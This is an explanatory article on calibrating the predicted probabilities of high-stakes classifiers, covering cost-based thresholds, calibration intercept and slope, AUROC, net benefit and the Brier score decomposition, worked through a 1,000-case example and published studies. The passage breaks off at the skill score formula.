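# Calibration of predicted probabilities in high-stakes classifiers: Brier scores, reliability diagrams and Platt scaling

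## Predicted probabilities and the decisions they feed

A risk classifier is a statistical or machine-learning model that takes the recorded facts about a case and returns the probability that the case belongs to a class of interest, such as malignant tumours or borrowers who will default. Analysts call this class the positive class and its members positives. People often use the predicted probability directly.

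Basing a decision on a predicted probability makes sense only if the probability is calibrated. For example, of all the cases given a 20% probability, about 20 in every 100 should turn out positive. Many classifiers are poorly calibrated, including some that sort cases very well. Two standard checks are the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between prediction and outcome, and the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequencies against predicted ones. A common correction is Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to a finished model's outputs.

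Several fields base decisions on the predicted probability itself. In medicine, a 2026 American guideline calls for cholesterol-lowering treatment when the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke is at least 5%, and for a high-intensity statin when it is at least 10% (summarised by Khan and Eaton in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*). In credit, the Basel capital rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, let a bank with its supervisor's approval use its own estimates of borrowers' probability of default to calculate how much capital it must hold. In criminal justice, the prison and probation service of England and Wales uses predicted rates of reoffending when it decides how intensively to supervise someone, according to Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Revalidation*. In content moderation, a platform can automatically delete messages whose predicted probability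 of harm is above one threshold and send those above a lower threshold to a human reviewer.

### From a case to an action

Most classifiers first compute a score, a single number that rises as a case looks more like the positives in the training data. The score need not be a probability. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes, scores a case by which side of the boundary it falls on and how far away it lies. A case that scores 1.7 looks more like a positive than one that scores 0.4, but neither number is a probability. Logistic regression includes a step that converts the score to a probability, but a support vector machine needs that step added.

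Decisions based on a predicted probability usually compare it with a fixed threshold. Cases at or above the threshold lead to action, such as a biopsy, a refusal or a deletion, and cases below it do not. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, uses weather to distinguish prediction from decision. Estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, while choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision problem. The library's default threshold is 0.5, but its developers warn that this suits few real uses. A doctor looking for tumours would want to follow up patients at probabilities much lower than 0.5, because a missed cancer does far more harm than another test.

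### Why the threshold follows from the costs

How much lower than 0.5 depends on the price of each kind of mistake. Take a case with probability p of being positive. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, or false alarm, which means acting on a negative case. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, or miss, which means leaving a positive case alone. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong only if the case is negative, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back goes wrong only if the case is positive, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

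(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general version, in which correct decisions may also have costs and each C is the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two Cs. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5, so anyone who accepts that default for a cancer test is, knowingly or not, treating a missed tumour and a needless biopsy as equally bad.

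If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* does the same calculation for a missed cancer against an unnecessary invasive procedure. If 100 cases each have a risk of exactly 20%, acting on all of them finds 20 positives and raises 80 false alarms, and the gains and losses cancel. A 20% threshold therefore means accepting up to four false alarms per true positive among cases at the threshold. Cases well above it bring fewer false alarms, so the whole group that gets the intervention normally has a better ratio than four to one.

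People have to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10% and thinks missing such a cancer is nine times worse than doing a needless biopsy. The doctor may lower the threshold for a patient with school-age children and raise it for one who dreads invasive procedures, though Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable for anyone to demand more than a 20% risk before accepting this biopsy.

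Specialists can disagree widely about the right threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. The usual recommended threshold for the advanced operation is 10%, but discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to three for every two. More data on the model's accuracy would not settle this disagreement, because it is about harms. Van Calster and colleagues also reject the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity (the share of positives above the threshold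 plus the share of negatives below it), because it treats the two shares as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

The best threshold can also vary from case to case. Elkan gives illustrative figures for a card company: refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the company should refuse a $100 purchase once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase at a little under 4%. It can therefore be rational to refuse a purchase that is almost certainly legitimate. A single case can also have more than one threshold. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), worked out two for doctors. Below the first, the doctor withholds treatment; above the second, the doctor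 treats at once; and between them, the doctor orders a test and bases the decision on the result.

These calculations treat p as the true probability. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if a model is calibrated and the decision-maker has no information beyond its output, the cost formula gives the best possible threshold, just as it would with the true probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that if the costs of errors change, the user of a calibrated model can move the threshold and keep the model.

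If predicted probabilities are not calibrated, a decision threshold does not correspond to the risk its users intend. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, report a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million patients. At the traditional 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention. The other model overestimated risk and selected 206. Its 20% corresponded to a lower real risk, so it applied a looser standard for intervention that nobody had chosen.

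The American statin thresholds also depend on the risk equations used. The American Heart Association's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) notes that the current equations give estimates about 40% to 50% lower than the older ones, and that a 3% cut-off on the new scale leads about as many US adults to consider a statin as a 5% cut-off did on the old. The guideline's writers knew that the scale had changed and adjusted for it. They also had trial evidence that statins do more good than harm at event rates of 3% or higher, which supports the cut-off independently of any model.

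### Base rate, odds and log-odds

The base rate is the share of cases in a population that are positive. Medical papers also call it prevalence or the event fraction. It varies widely between settings. In the study that tested ADNEX on new patients, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. Fewer than 0.5% of people under supervision in England and Wales go on to commit an offence grave enough to trigger a formal review, according to the prison and probation service's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance* (HMPPS, 2020, last revised March 2026). Before anyone examines a case, the base rate is the best estimate of the probability that it is positive. The cost formula does not include the base rate, so a low or high base rate does not by itself call for a correspondingly low or high threshold.

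Odds express a probability p as p / (1 − p), the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives back the probability. Odds are convenient for the threshold rule because the odds at the threshold equal the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above, and has no upper or lower limit. Logistic regression adds up the contributions of its inputs on this scale, and Platt scaling applies its correction there. The scale also spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. For example, 2% and 0.04% differ by less than two percentage points, but the second is fifty times smaller, and their log-odds are −3.9 and −7.8.

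| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | False alarms accepted per true positive, if this is the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 | 49 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 9 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 |

Multiplying the odds by a constant shifts the log-odds of every case by the same amount. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds and pushes probabilities away from 50%.

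### Training, calibration and test data

Building and checking a risk classifier takes labelled cases, meaning cases with known outcomes. Developers fit the model on the training set. If its outputs need correcting, they use the calibration set to fit a map from those outputs to better probabilities. They then judge the result on the test set, which should not have influenced any earlier step.

Analysts keep training data separate from the data they use for calibration and setting thresholds because a model does better on the cases it learned from than on new ones. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* explains that a map fitted to outputs on the training data pushes probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should. A threshold tuned on training data has a similar problem. When labelled cases are scarce, analysts often use cross-validation. They split the data into several parts, train on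 all but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until every case has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

Splitting a dataset can quickly leave small sets. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, which was malignant in 658 of them. A random four-to-one split left 2,695 women for training and 674 for testing, and only 140 women in the test set had a malignancy. A separate calibration set would have had to come from the same 3,369 women, leaving fewer for training or testing.

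A random split also tests a model only on the population it was developed on, which is called internal validation. External validation uses people from another place, period or setting. ADNEX, for instance, was developed on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and another team later tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. The later test is harder and more informative for a hospital that wants to use the model now.

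### A running example of 1,000 cases

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive, a base rate of 10%. The cases fall into three groups. Group A has 700 cases and 14 positives (2%), group B has 200 cases and 26 positives (13%), and group C has 100 cases and 60 positives (60%). Every case in a group receives the same prediction. Real models usually produce many more distinct values, but three make the arithmetic easy to check by hand. Suppose also that each group's share of positives equals its true risk, with no sampling error.

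If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%. Each false alarm then counts as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 4. Acting on nobody misses all 100 positives, for a total of 400. Acting on everybody raises 900 false alarms, for a total of 900. Acting on group C alone raises 40 false alarms and misses 40 positives, for a total of 200. Adding group B would catch 26 more positives, preventing 104 units of harm, but it would raise 174 more false alarms, bringing the total to 270. The best policy is therefore to act only on C, which matches the 20% threshold, since A, B and C are at 2%, 13% and 60%. If a miss were nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 10%. Acting on B would then be worthwhile too, because it would prevent 234 units of harm and add 174.

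Three models make predictions for these cases. Model 1 predicts each group's actual frequency. Model 2 multiplies Model 1's odds by 9, as can happen when developers train on an artificially balanced mix of positives and negatives. Model 3 doubles Model 1's log-odds, a simple form of overconfidence in which predictions are closer to 0 and 1 than the outcomes justify.

| Group | Cases | Positives | Observed share | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
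|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 14 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.155 | 0.0004 |
| B | 200 | 26 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.574 | 0.022 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.931 | 0.692 |

For example, Group B's probability of 0.13 corresponds to odds of 0.13 / 0.87, or 0.149. Model 2 multiplies these odds by nine to get 1.345, which converts back to a probability of 1.345 / 2.345, or 0.574. Model 3 doubles the log-odds, which squares the original odds to 0.0223 and gives a probability of 0.0223 / 1.0223, or 0.022.

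## Calibration and how it differs from discrimination

The three models in the running example rank the groups in the same order but give them different probabilities. Discrimination is a model's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones, and analysts assess it separately from calibration.

Write Y for the outcome, with 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and p̂ for the predicted probability. A model is calibrated in a given population if, for every value p that it predicts,

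P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p.

The left-hand side is the share of positives among cases given the prediction p. For group B it is 0.13, which matches Model 1's prediction but not Model 2's 0.574. The condition applies to sets of cases because a single patient either has a malignant tumour or does not, and one outcome cannot confirm or refute a prediction of 13%.

### Four levels of calibration

Matching the observed frequency at every predicted value is a demanding standard, and analysts with few cases often check a weaker one. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) described four levels of calibration, each of which implies the ones before it.

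Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the base rate. Model 1's average is 10%, which matches the base rate. Model 2's is 31.6%, which amounts to 316 expected positives among the 1,000 cases, when there are only 100. A program could meet this requirement by giving 5% to a random half of the cases and 15% to the other half. The average would be 10%, but both halves would contain about 10% positives.

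Weak calibration also requires the right spread, meaning that predictions on the whole are neither too close to 0 and 1 nor too close to the base rate. Analysts check the level with the calibration intercept and the spread with the calibration slope. Weak calibration means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

Moderate calibration is the condition P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p. Writers usually mean this when they call a model calibrated, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses it as the definition. A model can be weakly calibrated but not moderately calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients with one measurement that had a non-linear effect on risk, and fitted a logistic regression that ignored the non-linearity. On those same patients, the calibration intercept was 0 and the slope was 1, which standard logistic regression fitting guarantees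 on the training data, but the predictions were still miscalibrated at some levels of risk.

Strong calibration requires the prediction to be right for every combination of the model's inputs. Suppose group B consisted of 100 smokers with a 22% risk and 100 non-smokers with a 4% risk, and smoking was among the model's inputs. A prediction of 13% for all 200 would still be moderately calibrated, because together they would produce 26 positives. But it would be wrong for each person, and at a 20% threshold the smokers would miss an intervention they should have. If the model had no information on smoking, the same prediction could count as strongly calibrated, because the standard applies only to the inputs the model has.

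### The calibration intercept and slope

The statistician David Cox published the method behind the two numbers in 1958. An analyst takes cases with known outcomes, converts each prediction to log-odds, and fits a logistic regression with those log-odds as its only input:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p̂).

The coefficient b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions were too extreme (too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones), so their log-odds need shrinking. A slope above 1 means the predictions were too close to the base rate.

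The calibration intercept comes from a second fit, in which the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates only a:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + logit(p̂).

Here a is the single shift in log-odds that makes the average prediction match the observed event rate. It is negative if the model overestimated risk on average and positive if it underestimated risk. The a from the first fit cannot be interpreted this way because its value depends on the slope estimated with it.

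Model 2 multiplies Model 1's odds by 9, which adds ln 9, or 2.20, to every log-odds. Its calibration intercept is therefore −2.20 and its slope is 1. Model 3 doubles the log-odds, so its predictions are too extreme and its slope is 0.5. Its calibration intercept is positive, at +1.08, because at a base rate of 10% most cases have a risk below 50%, and doubling their log-odds lowers their predictions. Model 3 is therefore overconfident and also underestimates risk on average, with a mean prediction of 7.4%.

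Real models often show both kinds of error at once. The 2019 review by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for obstructed coronary arteries, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In Innsbruck the intercept was −1.04, which means the predicted odds were nearly three times too high, and the slope was 0.63, which means the predictions were too extreme. The predictions of ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model, were too low when researchers tested it on later patients. According to the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, its slope of 0.93 was close to the target, but its intercept was 0.81, so the predicted odds needed multiplying by about 2.2.

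The main advantage of these two numbers is that estimating them takes fewer cases than estimating a full curve of observed against predicted frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues recommend using at least 100 positives and 100 negatives to estimate them.

### Why strong calibration is out of reach

A strongly calibrated model would give each patient the correct risk for someone with exactly their characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian for four reasons. The model would need the right mathematical form, and nobody knows what that form is or whether one exists. Coefficients estimated from a finite sample tend to produce predictions that are too extreme. The model would have to include every non-linear effect and every interaction between inputs, which is unrealistic once some inputs are continuous. Finally, measurement error distorts the coefficients, and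 the distortion can vary between hospitals.

Checking for strong calibration is no easier. One simulation had four predictors with three values each, giving 81 possible combinations. The fitted model had the same form as the one that generated the data, which made good calibration easier to achieve. With only 100 test patients, many combinations contained a single patient, so the observed frequency could only be 0 or 100%. With 10,000 patients for fitting and another 10,000 for testing, the observed frequencies still did not match the predictions. They matched only with 10 million patients for each.

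Even weak calibration is hard to guarantee. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and built models from samples of up to 3,000 of them. The models included a penalised logistic regression and three tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on simulated data tables. A model counted as weakly calibrated if its intercept was within 0.1 of 0, its slope within 0.1 of 1, and its average prediction very close to the true average. With 3,000 patients, the regression and the two better foundation models passed in 63% to 83% of samples at a base rate of 10% or 30%, and in 35% to 50% at a base rate of 3%. A developer with a few thousand patients and a sound method can therefore still end up with a poorly calibrated model because of sampling variation.

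### AUROC and why it ignores calibration

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which medical papers often call the c statistic. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that the model cannot separate the two classes, and 1 means that every positive scores above every negative.

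The running example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a positive and a negative. A pair counts as one point if the positive ranks higher and half a point if the two tie. Each of the 60 positives in group C outranks the 860 negatives in A and B and ties with the 40 in C, for 860 + 20 = 880 points. Each of the 26 positives in B outranks 686 negatives and ties with 174, for 773 points. Each of the 14 positives in A ties with 686 negatives, for 343 points. The total is 52,800 + 20,098 + 4,802 = 77,700 points, and dividing by 90,000 gives an AUROC of 0.863.

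This calculation used only the order of the predictions. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order and keeps equal scores equal, so every pair earns the same points as before and the AUROC does not change. Multiplying odds by 9 and doubling log-odds are both strictly increasing, so Models 2 and 3 also score 0.863. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX, whose AUROC was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that figure unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

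A model can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. In the running example, a program that predicts 10% for every case is perfectly calibrated in the moderate sense, since 10% of the cases that receive that prediction are positive. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie, and nobody could use it to choose whom to treat. Model 2 ranks cases as well as Model 1 but predicts 93% where 60% of cases are positive, and 16% where 2% are.

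One of the British cardiovascular models and a recent detector of AI failures both rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. In the British comparison, the model that overestimated risk and selected nearly twice as many men had an AUROC of 0.776, against 0.771 for the well-calibrated one, so choosing by AUROC would have favored the model that overestimated risk. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a model named Jev as a detector of alignment failures in AI systems. Jev's median AUROC across the benchmarks was 0.905, but its average probability on a benchmark differed from the actual share of positives by a median of 12.5 percentage points. When all the benchmarks were pooled, its probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, so checking only the pooled data would have missed errors that affect a user working with one kind of case.

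### Net benefit

Net benefit expresses the cost of wrong probabilities in terms of decisions. For a threshold t, let TP be the number of positives at or above it, FP the number of negatives at or above it, and N the number of all cases. Then

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t).

The factor t / (1 − t), the odds at the threshold, sets the weight of a false alarm. At a 20% threshold it is 0.25. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of 0. The maximum net benefit is the base rate, which requires catching every positive with no false alarms.

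At a 20% threshold, Model 1 flags only the 100 cases in group C, of which 60 are positive and 40 negative. Its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.040 × 0.25 = 0.050. Model 2 flags the 300 cases in groups B and C, of which 86 are positive and 214 negative. Its net benefit is 0.086 − 0.214 × 0.25 = 0.0325. Per 1,000 cases, Model 1's net benefit is equivalent to finding 50 positives with no false alarms, and Model 2's to finding 32.5. The difference comes entirely from group B, which is not worth acting on at this threshold.

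| Predictions | Average | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | AUROC | Net benefit at 20% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10.0% | 0 | 1 | 0.863 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Model 2 | 31.6% | −2.20 | 1 | 0.863 | 0.0325 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 7.4% | +1.08 | 0.5 | 0.863 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 10% for everyone | 10.0% | 0 | cannot be estimated | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Model 3 does as well as Model 1 at the 20% threshold because its errors do not move any group across it. At the 10% threshold, its 2.2% prediction wrongly puts group B below it, so its users take no action on those cases and lose some benefit. Net benefit at a single threshold therefore reflects only the miscalibration that changes decisions at that threshold.

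A miscalibrated model can be worse than no model. At a 30% threshold, Model 2 still classifies 300 cases as positive, and its net benefit is −0.006, so its users would do better to act on nobody. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found the same problem in their ovarian tumour models. The versions trained on artificially balanced data had about the same AUROC as the others (0.79 to 0.80) but a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above.

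Moderate calibration rules this out, as Van Calster and colleagues prove. If a fraction F of all cases lies at or above the threshold t, and a share r of those cases is positive, the net benefit is F × (r − t) / (1 − t). In a moderately calibrated model r is at least t, because every prediction in that group is at least t and matches its frequency. The net benefit therefore cannot fall below 0, the value of acting on nobody. Below the threshold the share of positives is less than t, so acting on those cases too could only lower the net benefit. The model therefore also does at least as well as acting on everybody. Weak calibration does not guarantee either result. Strong calibration can raise the net benefit further. In the example with smokers, a model that told the two halves of group B apart would raise it from 0.050 to 0.0525 at a threshold of 20%.

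A user who knew that Model 2's odds were nine times too high could keep the model and raise the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.692. Only group C would then be above the cut-off, and the net benefit would return to 0.050, because the model ranks the groups correctly. But to find out that the odds are nine times too high, the user needs labelled cases from the relevant population, and could use the same cases to correct the probabilities.

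### An audit of cancer survival models

Ghawami (2026), in *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*, measured how often cancer survival models rank patients well but give wrong probabilities. The audit covered neural networks that predict survival from microscope images of tumours and genetic data. Developers of these networks mostly report only the concordance index, which extends the AUROC to survival times by measuring how often a model puts two patients in the right order of risk. Ghawami tested whether predicted survival probabilities matched actual survival at a single time, the median time of death among those who died in each test set.

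In the first experiment, Ghawami trained three models, SurvPath, MCAT and MMP, on data from 1,004 breast cancer patients, 149 of whom had died. Five rounds of cross-validation per model gave 15 tests. After correction for multiple testing, 12 of the 15 showed miscalibration: all five for MCAT, four for SurvPath and three for MMP. The second experiment used existing results for 11 architectures on five types of cancer, and 154 of its 275 tests showed miscalibration. On gliomas, a type of brain tumour, MCAT reached a concordance index of 0.817 but was miscalibrated in all five tests.

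The audit is better evidence that miscalibration is widespread than of how large it is. It used a test related to the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which Van Calster and colleagues advise against because it shows neither the direction nor the size of the error. At these sample sizes, the audit's test also rejected well-calibrated predictions 17% to 21% of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. That would explain roughly 58 failures out of 290, but Ghawami found 166. In the second experiment, Ghawami had to reconstruct survival curves from a single risk score per patient under an assumption that the models may not satisfy, so the reconstruction may have caused some of that experiment's failures.

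No model in the audit combined a concordance index above 0.65 with consistently good calibration. A baseline that used only genetic data failed only one test in 25, but it ranked patients poorly. One reason may be that, as with the constant prediction of 10%, a model that barely separates patients makes predictions near the average, which leaves little room for miscalibration.

Ghawami then applied Platt scaling to the three models from the first experiment, fitting the scaling for each round on predictions from the other four. With no correction for multiple tests, SurvPath's failures fell from five to one, MCAT's from five to two, and MMP's from four to three. The concordance index did not change, since Platt scaling kept the patients in the same order. Much of the error therefore came from converting rankings to probabilities, at least at the one time point Ghawami examined.

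### When ranking is enough

Some users never compare a probability with a threshold. A fraud team that can investigate 100 cases a day takes the 100 with the highest scores, and applying a strictly increasing function to the scores would not change that list. With 100 places, all three models in the running example select group C and find 60 positives. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that taking the highest scores is the best policy for such a task. It also proves that neither the Brier score nor a standard measure of calibration error reliably ranks models by how many positives they put on the list. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most of them evaluated models either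 on their top-ranked cases or at one fixed threshold.

Ranking is enough when the number of places is fixed, there is only one model and the scores have no later use, but any of these conditions can fail. Someone has to decide how many places to fill, and a ranking doesn't help with that. If the fraud team had 300 places, all three models would fill them with groups C and B, but at a 20% threshold the team would do better to leave 200 places empty. Even an apparently fixed limit can be flexible. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, study an intensive care unit that has three free beds but can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Staff need a probability to decide whether a patient's risk is high enough to justify a conversion.

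Lists may also mix scores from different models. Suppose two hospitals, one using Model 1 and the other Model 2, share 600 places, and each has 1,000 cases like those in the running example. Ranking by true risk would fill the places with both C groups and both B groups and find 172 positives. Ranking by predicted probability would put Model 2's group A, at 0.155, ahead of Model 1's group B, at 0.13. The last 200 places would then go to people with a true risk of 2%, and the total would fall to 150 positives, even though both models have an AUROC of 0.863.

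Scores can also be used in places their designers did not plan for. Somani and Joshi (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, studied advertising systems that use a relevance score as a probability in filtering, reranking and an auction. They found that scores calibrated at the start were no longer calibrated after selection. The smokers in group B show how this can happen. If a filter keeps only the smokers, the observed frequency for a prediction of 13% is 22%, although the model has not changed. Somani and Joshi refitted the probabilities at the point where the auction uses them, which cut the average calibration error there by 60% to 80% in a live test across two regions.

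People often read predicted probabilities directly. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples considering in vitro fertilisation. A model that greatly overstates their chance of a live birth gives them false hope, however well it ranks couples.

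## The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It uses every predicted value and needs no threshold, whereas AUROC uses only the ranking of the predictions and net benefit depends on a single threshold.

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that some grading systems tempted forecasters to "hedge", which meant announcing something other than what they expected because it would earn a better grade. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. For N cases with predictions pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative), the version in use today is

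Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. A prediction of 13% adds 0.0169 to the sum if the case turns out negative and 0.7569 if it turns out positive.

Brier's original formula added up the squared errors for every class, so a forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance was scored on both that and the 30% chance of no rain. With two classes the two squared errors are always equal, so his scores are exactly twice as large as modern ones. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on today's. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21. Both scales are still in use, and scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss* has an option to halve the score, which is applied by default only when there are two classes, according to its documentation.

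### Why the true probability scores best

Take a case whose true probability of being positive is q, and suppose the model predicts p. With probability q the squared error is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the prediction. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

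Some reasonable-looking scores reward dishonest predictions. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) discusses one of them, the average absolute difference between prediction and outcome. If the true probability is 10%, an honest prediction has an expected absolute error of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while a prediction of zero has an expected error of only 0.10. Under that score a forecaster should always round to 0 or 1, which is the hedging Brier wanted to stop. With squared errors, the honest prediction has an expected score of 0.09 and the prediction of zero has 0.10, so the honest prediction is better.

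Under this formula, a prediction that is off by ε raises the expected score by ε², whatever the true probability or the direction of the error. An error of ten percentage points therefore adds 0.01. For a case from group B, with a true risk of 13%, predictions of 3% and 23% both raise the expected score from 0.1131 to 0.1231.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Brier noticed that a good score requires predictions that match the observed frequencies and are often near 0 or 1. He also compared 85 rain forecasts with what followed. Rain came no more than half the time after forecasts of 80% or higher, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score exactly into parts that separate the two requirements.

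Suppose the model issues only a few distinct predictions, as in the running example. Let group k contain a share wₖ of all cases, with prediction pₖ and observed share of positives rₖ, and let b be the base rate. The algebra of the previous section works for observed shares as well as for true probabilities, so the average squared error within group k is (pₖ − rₖ)² + rₖ(1 − rₖ). Averaging over the groups gives

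Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − rₖ)² + Σ wₖrₖ(1 − rₖ).

Since the group shares average out to the base rate, the second sum equals b − Σ wₖrₖ². The spread of the group shares around the base rate, Σ wₖ(rₖ − b)², equals Σ wₖrₖ² − b². Adding the two gives b(1 − b), so the second sum is b(1 − b) minus the spread. Therefore

Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − rₖ)² − Σ wₖ(rₖ − b)² + b(1 − b),

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

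Reliability is the average squared gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Despite its name, it is a penalty, and a calibrated model has a reliability of 0. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies lie from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is largest, at 0.25, when the base rate is 50%.

In the running example, uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. Resolution is 0.7 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0297, most of it from group C. Both terms are the same for all three models because the models sort cases into the same groups, so only reliability differs. For Model 2, reliability is 0.7 × 0.135² + 0.2 × 0.444² + 0.1 × 0.331² = 0.0631, and group B accounts for over 60% of that.

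| Predictions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0.0297 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 33% |
| Model 2 | 0.0631 | 0.0297 | 0.090 | 0.123 | −37% |
| Model 3 | 0.0035 | 0.0297 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 29% |
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0% |

Model 2 does worse than a program that predicts 10% for everyone, even though it ranks the cases far better.

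Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same three terms in a shorter and clearer way. It scores the issued predictions, a corrected set in which each prediction is replaced by the frequency observed for it, and the base rate applied to every case. For Model 2, these scores are 0.123, 0.060 and 0.090. Reliability is the issued score minus the corrected score, 0.063, which is how much correction would lower the Brier score. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the corrected score, 0.030, which is how much the model's sorting of cases lowers the score once its probabilities are right. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecast verification, note that statistical correction can in principle remove the reliability penalty but cannot add resolution.

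On real data, most models give almost every case a different prediction, so analysts group nearby predictions into bins. Siegert explains that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score. Small bins are a worse problem, because if every case had its own bin, each observed frequency would be 0 or 1, and the corrected predictions would equal the outcomes and get a perfect score of 0. The abstract of *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* gives the general result that a split calculated from a finite sample overstates what recalibration could achieve.

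### The skill score

A Brier score of 0.060 means little without a reference. The skill score supplies one:

skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the model) / (Brier score of a reference).

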